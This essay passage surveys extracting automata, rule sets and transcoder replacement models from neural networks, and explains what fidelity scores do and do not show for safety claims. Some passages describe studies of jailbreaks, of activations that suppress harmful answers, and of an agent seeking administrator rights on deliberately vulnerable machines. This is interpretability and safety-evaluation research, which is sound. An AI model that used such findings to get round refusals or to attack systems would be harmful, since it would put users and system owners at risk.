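Because the network's own output settles every conflict, every counterexample is real, and every state in the final automaton comes from the network's behavior on a particular input. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the proposed automaton agrees with the rough one, and both may differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues say that this convergence does not guarantee equivalence. In one of their experiments, the program accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. They try to prevent such early stops by supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start, and by making the first split drastic enough to create up to 1,024 regions.

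### What the method found in 2018

The networks in these experiments were GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of recurrent network, and were tiny by current standards. On seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each time. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated regular languages, and in 36 cases the extracted automaton accepted exactly the language used for training.

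The most informative test used balanced parentheses with letters in between. A finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting, so it can be right only up to some depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM until each classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, then ran L* for up to 400 seconds with each way of finding counterexamples.

| Network | Way of finding counterexamples | Agreement with the network on the training set | Nesting depth reached |
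|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Regions | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Nearly every counterexample from the region method added one more level of nesting to the automaton. With the GRU, random sampling found "))" almost at once, found a second counterexample about half a minute later, and then found nothing more. The LSTM's 94.19% is high for an automaton that tracks only three levels of nesting. The region method also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had made no mistakes in training.

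In another test, an LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 1.6 seconds of searching, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Of the seven counterexamples the method found in all, the network misclassified three, and only the proposed automaton was wrong on the other four. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds.

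The automaton itself was useless. After about three minutes L* proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the program ran out of time while refining it. Weiss and colleagues report that whenever a network has failed to learn a simple language, the method soon finds misclassified strings, builds a large automaton and times out. They suspect that no small automaton could describe what the email network had learned. A team in this position has no surrogate to argue from, but it still has "25.net", which needs no linking premise because anyone can check it by running the network once.

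### Moore machines from transformers

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the method to small transformers. A Moore machine is a finite automaton whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject", so it can also describe a network that predicts which symbols may come next. A transformer has no state vector that it updates symbol by symbol, so Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the output layer instead. Other researchers had trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted an automaton from that network. This adds a second surrogate and so a second linking premise.

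One-layer transformers were trained three times on each of seven simple languages, with training strings of 32 symbols and test strings of 100. For five of the languages, the extraction returned the correct automaton in all three runs.

The results for Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones, are more worrying. The transformers had learned it only for short strings. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and over the last ten positions of the long test strings they were right 45.8% of the time. Yet in two of the three runs the extraction returned a perfect Parity machine in less than a quarter of a second. Over those last ten positions, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. The search starts with short strings, on which the transformers were right, and it stopped before reaching the long ones.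 Adriaensen and Maene attribute the disagreement to the transformers' imperfect learning. That is a fair defence of the extraction method, but a safety team that read the machine would wrongly conclude that the network can tell odd from even at any length.

Extraction did better at exposing a flaw in training. When the transformers saw only valid strings, they never learned what to do after a string had become invalid. For the language of strings containing only ones, their accuracy on the last ten positions of the test strings fell to zero. The extracted machines agreed with these transformers 100% of the time and lacked the state for strings that contain a zero. Adriaensen and Maene add that sequence accuracy, a popular score, can miss this flaw entirely because it counts a string as rejected at the first symbol the network marks as invalid and ignores all later predictions.

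### Language models and agents

Nobody has extracted a complete automaton from a large language model in this way. Agarwal and colleagues describe a route for a transformer with one attention layer. They rewrite the attention calculation as a recurrent network and fit a weighted automaton, which assigns each string a number (such as a probability) instead of a yes or no. The fitting step needs the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a maximum length of two, the table of outputs would have over 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports that only a few works address the verification of transformers.

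Work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, has mostly stopped using queries. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) explains that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it operates live software, and learns from two to ten recorded runs instead. L* also needs consistent answers, but an agent built on a language model may act differently in the same situation. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact state machines from recorded runs and uses them to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop bad runs early.

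In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, had a language model sort the commands and responses into categories, and learned a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition. In one scenario, the chain showed that the agent used an exploitable setting immediately after discovering it only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. When they used the chains to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller model, its success rate rose from 1.7% to 38.3%. The chains had clearly captured something useful about the tasks, but they could do this without accurately modelling the original agent.

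In the same scenario, every path in the chain eventually led to success, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that this describes only the observed paths. The procedure has no equivalence query, so it does not search for behaviour missing from the recordings. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of ten, 20 independent runs have about a 12% chance of containing no example of it, and a chain learned from runs without an example would have no path to that behaviour.

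## Rules and replacement models for large language models and other foundation models

Decision trees and rule sets are no easier than automata to extract from a large language model. The only features readily available in a prompt are its tokens, and adding a word at the front makes a condition such as "the seventh token is *not*" useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and a program like TREPAN, which generates inputs by drawing each feature separately, would produce almost entirely gibberish. The output is also difficult to handle because a language model produces it one token at a time and can advise discharge in thousands of wordings.

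*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) explains that as a model's behaviour gets more complex, a surrogate becomes less faithful unless it also gets more complex or covers only a small region. Researchers who study foundation models (large networks that developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks) have therefore mostly stopped trying to turn the whole network into rules. Some replace certain parts of the network and keep the rest. Others write rules for a single task, or for the last step, which turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction.

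### Transcoders and the full replacement model

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, a kind of small feedforward network), which process each position separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored a substitute for the MLP called a transcoder. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few of them are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. (In a decision tree, a feature is a column of the input, such as age. Here it is a unit inside the copy.)

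At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models from a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in layer 3 takes its input from layer 3, but it can contribute to the MLP output of layer 3 and of every later layer. The copy of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here a(*k*) lists how active each feature in layer *k* is, and W(*k*→ℓ) contains the weights for those features' contributions to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps the copy readable but makes it somewhat less accurate.

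Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest versions averaged 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

The full replacement model replaces every MLP with the transcoder and leaves attention unchanged. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, also gives a figure of about 50%.

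The normalised reconstruction error, roughly the share of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce, was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. Errors of this size can still lead to a different token half the time because they build up from layer to layer. Each layer of the transcoder learned from the original network's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations already distorted by errors in earlier layers.

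Agreement also depends on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and its copy, on prompts from a narrow study of how agents handle memory. The models and transcoders differ too, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still, a safety team shouldn't expect the copy to agree as often on ordinary text.

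Replacements for other models also have sizeable errors. Cross-layer transcoders from the open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained for two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of an image-generating model at once, with errors of 4% to 30% in the parts that process the image and about 1% or less in the parts that process the text prompt. Scale is also an obstacle. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open collection of such tools, has single-layer transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for models of 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

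### Correcting the copy for one prompt

Because the full replacement model disagrees with the network so often, Ameisen and colleagues mostly study a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original network on one prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other), the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's. They then fix the replacement model's attention patterns and scaling factors at the recorded values and add the differences as error terms. On that prompt, the corrected model's activations and outputs match the network's exactly.

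This match follows from arithmetic. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, the error term is 2, and 8 + 2 = 10. A transcoder that always output 0 would have an error term of 10 and match just as well. Exact agreement on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the features are right.

The correction doesn't carry over to other prompts either. If the MLP outputs 6 on a second prompt and the transcoder outputs 7, adding the first prompt's error term gives 9, which is worse than no correction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to one input, so the corrected copy behaves identically to the original model only on that input.

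Researchers use the corrected copy to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on the way to the output. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for saying each word's first letter, and end at a feature for saying "DAG". Error terms appear in such graphs as nodes with outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the copy explains where they come from.

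Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from sources other than error terms. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while single-layer transcoders had 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for its two small models.

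Error terms can dominate in the cases a safety team needs to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. They point out that the transcoder was likely to do badly on a prompt so unlike typical text, but attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose.

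Fixing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the computation. When a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for the text that follows "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because attention did that. In February 2026, according to the project notes for its *Llamascopium* software, the OpenMOSS research team introduced "Complete Replacement Models", which also replace attention with sparse units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, can now draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

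Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that become inactive when the model recognises a name. If the model invents facts about a person, it may be because one of these features was inactive when it should have been active. A safety team that looked only at the active features would miss this cause.

### Whether the copy computes the way the network does

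Even a copy with small error terms might reach the network's activations by different steps. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the network and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

They also made matching changes inside the copy and the network. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for a short step, such as one feature activating another, than for a long chain from prompt to output.

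Cross-layer transcoders can also skip intermediate steps in a network's computation. Suppose a network computes B from A and then C from B. Features that detect A can contribute directly to later layers, so the transcoder can produce C from A without using B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model with a known mechanism. The transcoder turned multi-step computations into sums of single steps, yet its explanations still matched the model's behaviour. Such a transcoder is misleading evidence for a safety claim about whether the network computes B.

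Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, raise a more basic doubt about whether most transcoder features correspond to anything in the network. They built an alternative replacement model by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a small linear correction to their combined output. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, this replacement model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than a transcoder-based one did, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs much less precisely. So a replacement model with lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily behave more like the network. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, but they hadn't trained a correction.

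Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and roughly half of those closely resembled a single neuron of the original MLP.

They then tested whether small changes to the input affect the transcoder's output in the same way as the MLP's. The alignment was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The neuron-like features accounted for nearly all of it, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

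These tests covered only small changes, and the models had at most 27 billion parameters. Features without a match may still help people find concepts that no single neuron represents. But if a safety case relies on a feature labelled "deception", reviewers should ask whether it would reappear if the transcoder were retrained.

### MechaRule: tying rules to neurons

Sovrano and colleagues do extract rules from language models, but for one task at a time, and they tie each rule to a part of the network. Their method, MechaRule, works like this for arithmetic:

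1. They give the model a large set of problems (for addition, every pair of numbers from 0 to 299) and record which answers are right. Another language model compares right and wrong answers and proposes conditions that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". A rule-learning program combines the most useful conditions into if-then rules that predict success.
2. Each rule divides the problems into those it covers and those it doesn't. A fast approximate method then shortlists the activations that seem to matter for this contrast, about 43,000 of them in the arithmetic runs on the smallest model.
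3. The program switches off a whole group of activations by replacing them with their average values. If this might change at least 20% of the outcomes on either side of the rule, the program splits the group in two and tests both halves. It continues until it reaches single activations.
4. For each activation it finds, the program learns a new rule that predicts when switching off that activation changes the outcome.

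An invented example of a finished rule is "if the result is between 175 and 200, switching off activation 812 changes a correct answer to an incorrect one." Sovrano and colleagues call these activations neurons, but each is one number in an MLP's output. The neurons in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study are units inside the MLP.

Testing activations in groups saves a lot of work. If only one of 1,024 activations matters, and groups without it have no effect, repeated halving finds it in 21 tests. The search can fail when an activation has a clear effect alone but not as part of a large group.

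Sovrano and colleagues tested MechaRule on arithmetic and jailbreaking (getting a model to give harmful help that it should refuse) in three open models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J-6B. The method found 1,749 activations across the six combinations of model and task. For 399 of them (23%), the final rule had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 on new examples, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. The other activations may still matter, but the method found no rule that predicted their effects as well.

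Switching off at least one of these activations changed the outcome for 97.6% to 100% of the correct answers and successful jailbreaks. High coverage is easy to reach with so many activations. If 40 activations each changed 20% of outcomes independently, 99.99% of outcomes would change when at least one of them was switched off. GPT-J solved only about 2% of the arithmetic problems, so its 100% coverage is based on very few answers.

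Sovrano and colleagues tested whether the initial rules mattered by shuffling the labels before learning the rules, which produced fake rules. The number of good final rules fell from 399 to 124, so a rule that doesn't match the network's behaviour makes the relevant neurons harder to locate. However, the method still found 342 good final rules when it grouped the examples by the model's internal activations instead of using initial rules. A good final rule also doesn't prove that the initial rule was right, since fake initial rules still led to 124 good ones.

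They tested every shortlisted activation separately, for one initial rule in each of ten comparisons, to measure what the group search missed. The group search found 791 of the 1,198 activations that mattered (66.0%), including 129 of the 133 with the strongest effects (97.0%), using about 2% of the computation that separate testing required.

The group search did much worse at finding activations that hold back harmful answers, which matter most for safety. The exhaustive test found 19 activations in the two Qwen models that, when switched off, turned a substantial share of safe answers into harmful ones. The group search found only one of these. A safety team therefore couldn't use the group search to argue that no single activation holds back harmful answers.

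MechaRule's final rules describe the network with an activation switched off, while the deployed network runs with it on. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions show an activation is necessary for an outcome, but not sufficient. The rules can support a claim about what an output depends on, but they don't limit what the network may output.

### Four tests for rules about tabular models

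Tabular foundation models make predictions from new tables without further training. For example, given rows for past patients, labelled *keep* or *discharge*, and an unlabelled row for a new patient, such a model predicts the missing label. The columns can change from one table to the next, so a rule about a particular column, such as blood oxygen, couldn't describe the model in general. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) instead looked for rules about how a model gets from the labelled rows to its answer.

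They studied TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2 on 49 classification datasets, and two rules did best:

- **Weighted vote.** Each labelled row votes for its own label, with a weight equal to the attention it receives at a late layer. If three past patients have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first has the label *keep*, the rule gives *keep* a probability of 0.7.
- **Nearest average.** The rule averages the model's final internal representations of the *keep* patients, and does the same for the *discharge* patients. It then picks the label whose average is closer to the new patient's representation.

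Biloš and colleagues accept a rule as a faithful surrogate only if it passes four tests:

1. Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is at least 0.8 on held-out data.
4. The rule still works after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the model that the rule refers to.

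| Model and task | Best rule | Model's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, classification | Weighted vote | 85.4% | 80.4% | Passes on 40 of 49 datasets |
| TabICLv2, classification | Nearest average | 86.4% | 85.4% | Passes on 43 of 49 datasets |
| Mitra, classification | Weighted vote | 86.0% | 81.5% | Fails on accuracy |
| TabICLv2, regression (predicting a number) | None | – | – | No simple rule reproduces the predictions |

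For TabPFNv2's regression version, Biloš and colleagues report that the vote works much as it does for classification.

The average accuracy gap for TabPFNv2 is 5.0 points, wider than the 4.5 points that disqualified Mitra. This is compatible with the rule passing on 40 datasets, because that count treats each dataset separately. But if both results come from the same runs, the rule must do very badly on some of the other nine datasets. Even if the gap were a full 3 points on all 40 that passed, it would have to average about 14 points on the rest. The number of classes helps somewhat to predict where the rule will do badly. The correlation between the vote and the model averages 0.93 with two classes but only 0.80 with ten, which is below the threshold.

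The intervention test checks whether the parts in the rule are enough to produce the prediction, which matching outputs alone would not show. In the main intervention they describe for TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues gave every labelled row equal attention at the late layer, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what a model would get by always choosing the most common class. This shows that the model needs its usual attention pattern, but not that the pattern is enough to produce the prediction. They say that later MLPs may also contribute when there are many classes.

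The rules predicted how the models would fail. If TabPFNv2 works like a weighted vote, then changing the labels of the rows with the most weight should corrupt its answers, and this attack did reduce its accuracy. The rules were not interchangeable. The weighted vote was only 47.0% accurate when Biloš and colleagues applied it to TabICLv2, and the nearest-average rule was only 52.3% accurate on TabPFNv2. The two models are about equally accurate but seem to reach their answers differently, which is an example of the Rashomon effect.

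Biloš and colleagues say that the rules reproduce input-output behaviour and are not claims about internal computation. The vote also takes its attention weights from the network and doesn't explain how earlier layers produced them. So the hospital could use the vote to see which past patients had the most influence on a prediction, but not to show that the model always answers *keep* when blood oxygen is below 88%.

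## What fidelity scores measure and what they allow one to conclude

Biloš and colleagues test their rules with measures that include a correlation, a gap in accuracy and Cohen's kappa. A rule can do well on one and badly on another, because each measure leaves something out.

### Agreement on answers

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate *g* gives the same answer as the network *f*:

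fidelity = (number of inputs with *g(x)* = *f(x)*) / (number of inputs)

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this count from probabilistic fidelity, the probability that *f* and *g* agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The count describes only the records in the test set, so a claim about next year's patients concerns the probability, which the team can only estimate.

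High label agreement is easy to reach when one answer is rare. If the hospital's network outputs *keep* for 97% of patients, a surrogate that outputs *keep* for everyone agrees with it 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two models' outputs were independent, with each model predicting each class as often as it does now. For the constant surrogate, p_e = 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97, which equals p_o, so κ = 0.

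Kappa and raw agreement can rank two comparisons in opposite orders. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic judges of whether a language model's written reasoning was faithful. The judges agreed on 82.3% of cases for one type of prompt, with a kappa of 0.35, and on 80.8% for another, with a kappa of 0.42.

In safety work, one answer is usually rare. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, warns that kappa becomes unstable in this situation and recommends reporting raw agreement beside it. Kappa also takes little account of the direction of a disagreement. Suppose the network advises *discharge* for 30 of 1,000 patients. Tree A advises it for 20 of those 30 and for nobody else, so it misses ten of the network's discharges. Tree B advises it for all 30 and for ten others, so it misses none. Both trees agree with the network on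 990 patients, and their kappas are close (0.80 and 0.85).

Precision and recall separate the two cases. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) computes both for rule sets by treating the original model's prediction as the truth. For the answer *discharge*, tree A has 100% precision and 67% recall, and tree B has 75% precision and 100% recall. A team arguing that the network never does something should ask for recall, because the dangerous outputs that the surrogate misses do the most harm to that argument.

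### Agreement on probabilities

Many networks output a probability, and label agreement throws most of it away. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label. Researchers who want to keep the difference often compare log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at a probability of 50% and about 4.6 at 99%. The usual score is

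R² = 1 − Σ(*f(x)* − *g(x)*)² / Σ(*f(x)* − average of *f*)²

where *f(x)* and *g(x)* now stand for log-odds. The denominator is the error of a surrogate that always outputs the network's average, so R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one no better than that constant.

R² measures errors relative to the spread of the network's outputs, so it can be high despite errors that matter if the outputs vary widely. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that surrogates for neural networks had an average R² of 0.941 but were still off by 0.269 log-odds on average, enough to turn a risk of 50% into one of 57%. R² also does not account for the threshold at which a probability becomes a decision.

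Some papers report r², the squared correlation, which looks similar but is less strict. A surrogate whose log-odds are always 3 too high has an r² of 1, even though it turns a 10% risk into a 69% risk.

### Rules without an answer and regions with more errors

A rule set needs a coverage score, which is the share of inputs that get an answer, and a precision score for each rule. A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions for which the network gives the same answer as the rule. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) scores fidelity separately for each rule because each describes only a subset of the inputs.

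Neither precision nor coverage is much use alone. An analyst can raise the average precision by deleting the rules for difficult patients, and only the coverage will show it. Perfect precision may also be based on few records. If 30 records satisfy a rule and the network agrees with the rule on all 30, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

For surrogates that answer on every input, the corresponding problem is that errors can gather in one place. Burger writes the overall error *D* as a weighted average of the errors in separate regions, where each weight *w* is the share of test inputs that fall in that region:

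*D* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*D*ₖ

Burger trained a small network on an artificial two-dimensional task and chose 50 points where its output was close to 50%. Around each point he sampled random inputs and fitted a simple local surrogate to the network's outputs on them. The surrogate's squared error in probability averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point it was supposed to explain. At the point itself, its probability was wrong by 19 percentage points on average. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell close to the point, so they contributed 0.043 × 0.109 ≈ 0.005, less than a tenth of the overall error. Points on a decision boundary are hard to imitate, so the error near the point may not be twice the average in other cases, but any region with a small weight in the average adds little to the overall error.

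The regions can also be groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure how far fidelity in the worst-served group falls below the average:

maximum gap = the largest value, over all groups *j*, of (overall fidelity − fidelity in group *j*)

In tests of four explanation methods on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants, fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average.

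A fidelity score also depends on where the test inputs come from. Many methods make them by adding random noise to real records. When Burger did this with five columns of US census data, 72.9% of the results were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better, at 73.2%. Resampling nearby real records produced no impossible inputs. A fidelity score computed on the noisy records would mostly measure agreement with the network on records that no real person could have.

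### Agreement on reasons

All the measures so far compare outputs. ShapGAP, which Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, introduced, compares what the outputs depend on. It uses SHAP, a widely used method that takes the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, and divides that difference among the input features. If S_f(*x*) and S_g(*x*) are the lists of feature contributions for the network and the surrogate, then

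ShapGAP = average over all test inputs of ‖S_f(*x*) − S_g(*x*)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. (A second version compares only their directions.) Suppose both models lower a patient's probability of discharge by 0.3, the network because of low oxygen and the surrogate because of a fast pulse. The outputs match, but the lists are (−0.3, 0) and (0, −0.3), and the distance between them is 0.42.

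Mariotti and colleagues tried this on a breast cancer dataset and a German credit dataset. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, matched the original model's predictions better than small decision trees did, but its ShapGAP was much larger. For the credit data, the original model was itself a pool of decision trees, so it isn't surprising that single trees resembled it more. The comparison also requires both lists of contributions to be in the same units, because contributions to log-odds and to probabilities would look far apart even for two identical models.

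DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists other ways to compare what two models base their outputs on. One counts how many of the most important features the two models share. Another finds, for each model, the smallest change to an input that would alter its output, and compares the changes.

These scores come closer to measuring faithfulness than label agreement does, but they still don't measure it. SHAP values are usually approximations, and they credit features one at a time, so they can miss interactions. Model-agnostic SHAP values depend only on the output a model gives for each input. Two models that give the same output for every possible input would therefore have a ShapGAP of zero, even if they computed those outputs in entirely different ways.

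Explanations can also change while fidelity barely changes. In another of Burger's experiments, local surrogates imitated a pool of decision trees on census data. Shuffling columns among the sampled records changed which feature looked most important in 16% to 20% of cases, while the squared error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Even drawing a fresh sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Fidelity would therefore have given a team no reason to prefer one of these explanations to another.

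### A bound on unsafe outputs

Label agreement does support one kind of inference about the network. Call an output unsafe if the safety team has ruled it out for that input, such as *discharge* for a patient whose blood oxygen is below 88%. Take any input on which the network's output is unsafe. Either the surrogate gives the same output, which is then unsafe too, or the two models disagree. So

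P(network unsafe) ≤ P(surrogate unsafe) + P(they disagree)

More generally, the rate at which two classifiers disagree is never greater than the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with any third classifier. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) call this well known in *Learning from Multiple Sources*.

All three probabilities must refer to the same distribution of inputs. If the team measures how often the tree is unsafe on this year's patients but measures disagreement on synthetic patients, the sum does not bound how often the network is unsafe on either group. The same problem arises if the fidelity score dates from last summer and a winter outbreak has since tripled the share of patients with low oxygen.

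The bound works well for claims about frequency. Suppose that, among pneumonia patients, the tree advises *discharge* for 14% and disagrees with the network on 2%. The network then advises discharge for at most 16%, which supports the claim that it does so for fewer than one in five. Swapping the two models in the bound shows that the network advises discharge for at least 12%. This lower limit means a surrogate can also be evidence against a network. If a tree is unsafe on 5% of inputs and disagrees with the network on 1%, the network is unsafe on at least 4%.

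For differences between groups, Balagopalan and colleagues prove an exact relation rather than a bound. The surrogate's gap between two groups minus the network's gap equals the difference between the groups in the average of *g* − *f*. Suppose a tree recommends *discharge* for 40% of men and 40% of women, so it appears to treat them equally. If the network recommends discharge for 35% of men and 45% of women, the tree's rate is 5 points too high for men and 5 points too low for women. With equal numbers of men and women, these errors cancel in the overall average, and fidelity could still be 95%.

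### The discharge tree at 99% fidelity

Every path on which blood oxygen is below 88% ends in *keep* in the hospital's tree, so the tree is never unsafe. Suppose that it agrees with the network on exactly 99% of patients, and that 0.8% of patients have oxygen that low. The bound gives

P(network unsafe) ≤ 0 + 1% = 1%

The team already knew that the rate of unsafe discharges could not exceed 0.8%, because only patients with low oxygen can receive one and they make up 0.8% of all patients. A network that discharged every one of them would disagree with the tree on that 0.8%, which is within the 1% disagreement that a fidelity score of 99% allows. The score therefore provides no information about the hazard region.

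Overall fidelity would have to be at least 99.9992% to guarantee that no more than one in a thousand patients with low oxygen is unsafely discharged. This is because disagreement could affect at most 0.8% × 0.1% of all patients, or 8 in a million.

A better plan is to sample the hazard region itself. The team draws 3,000 patients at random from those with low oxygen, runs both models, and finds no disagreement. As with the random strings that test an automaton, if the true disagreement rate were ε, the probability of this result would be at most e^(−3000ε), which is below 5% for any ε above ln(20)/3000, or about 0.1%. So the team can be 95% confident that the network discharges no more than 0.1% of patients with low oxygen, which is 0.8% × 0.1%, or 8 per million patients overall. A hospital that makes 100,000 of these decisions a year could expect fewer than one unsafe discharge a year.

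The patients must be drawn independently from the population that the claim is about. If 0.8% of records belong to that population, a hospital would need about 375,000 records to find 3,000 such patients. It may be tempted to generate the missing patients by computer, but the guarantee would then cover computer-generated patients. The sample must also be new, because if the team grew the tree from the same 3,000 records, the agreement would partly reflect the tree's fit to those records.

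Ozaki and colleagues study guarantees for a tree that someone fits and checks on the same data. The sample must then grow with the logarithm of the number of trees the method could have produced. When the fitted tree makes no errors on the sample, the standard requirement is

*m* ≥ (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ)

where *m* is the sample size, *N* the number of possible trees and δ the accepted risk of error. With *N* = 3²² (about 31 billion), the smallest count that Ozaki and colleagues use, the same 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 27,000 patients instead of 3,000. Their own formula would give only about 20,000, but a step in the printed proof replaces a factor of 1 with ε, which is too favourable. Testing a finished tree on fresh records is much cheaper.

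Even with a perfect result on the 3,000 patients, the hospital couldn't claim that the network never discharges a patient with low oxygen. That result would only put an upper limit on how often this might happen. Ruling it out would take a proof that covers every input.

### Testing the network directly

One obvious objection is that these conclusions don't require a surrogate. In the hazard region the tree always outputs *keep*, so checking whether the network agrees with the tree is the same as checking whether the network outputs *keep*. The 3,000 runs therefore test the network directly, and the figure of 8 per million follows from them without the tree. Likewise, anyone who measures a surrogate's errors for men and for women already has the network's outputs for both groups and can compute the network's gap directly.

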